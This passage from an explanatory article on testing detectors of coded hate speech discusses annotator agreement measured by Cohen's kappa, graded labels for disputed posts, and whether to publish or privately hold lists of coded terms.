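Even informed readers won't always agree. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each call 10% of posts hateful would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of posts even if they labelled at random. If they agree on 90%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In a trial round, de Kock's specialists reached kappas of 0.76 and 0.79 with a member of the research team. The two people who labelled opioid tweets for Carpenter and colleagues reached only 0.56.

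Agreement between annotators can also depend on the question. Thirty-three volunteers, most of them familiar with queer slang, relabelled part of the SLAyiNG data. On a scale similar to kappa, their agreement with the main annotator was 0.79 on whether a definition fitted the sentence, 0.66 on whether the sentence was harmful, and 0.22 on whether the writer belonged to the group. Whether coded language is harmful often depends on whether the writer belongs to the group, so a single label for harm can rest on an unrecorded guess about the writer.

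Some disagreements between annotators disappear with more information. An annotator may change a label after learning that "Skype" can be a slur, or after seeing the rest of the thread. Testers can collect labels before and after providing each kind of information to separate missing knowledge from real differences of judgement. If informed annotators still disagree, reducing their labels to a single verdict hides that disagreement. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a score should reflect how far people agree. If six of ten informed readers consider a post hostile, a score of 0.6 would represent their judgements better than a confident yes.

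Dropping disputed posts makes a test cleaner but easier, because readers are especially likely to disagree about posts with dog whistles, whose hateful meaning the writer can deny. Testers could report results for unanimous and disputed posts separately. A control that matches the annotators on unanimous posts and gives middling scores to disputed ones may be working as well as anyone could expect.

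### Whether to publish the terms

Other researchers can check a test only if they can see its contents. Published glossaries also help moderators, teachers and the people whom the codes target. But a list of codes can introduce them to new readers and show current users which terms outsiders have discovered, which may prompt them to choose others. Later models may also train on a published glossary, and the test would then measure whether they remember the terms rather than whether they can work out unfamiliar ones.

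Researchers differ in how much they release publicly. De Kock and colleagues give their forum posts and models only to verified researchers who ask for them. Veloso and colleagues published the harmless sentences, but they share 121 others that may be harmful and seem to come from members of the group only on request.

A test of new codes could combine these approaches. The testers could publish the method, the scoring software and the terms already widely known. They could keep the newest terms on a private server, where other teams submit a control and receive only its scores. After a year or so, when those terms have spread or fallen out of use, the testers could release them and add newer ones to the server. Each score would need a date and the version of the term list, because a control that caught 80% of the codes in one year's list may catch far fewer in the next year's.
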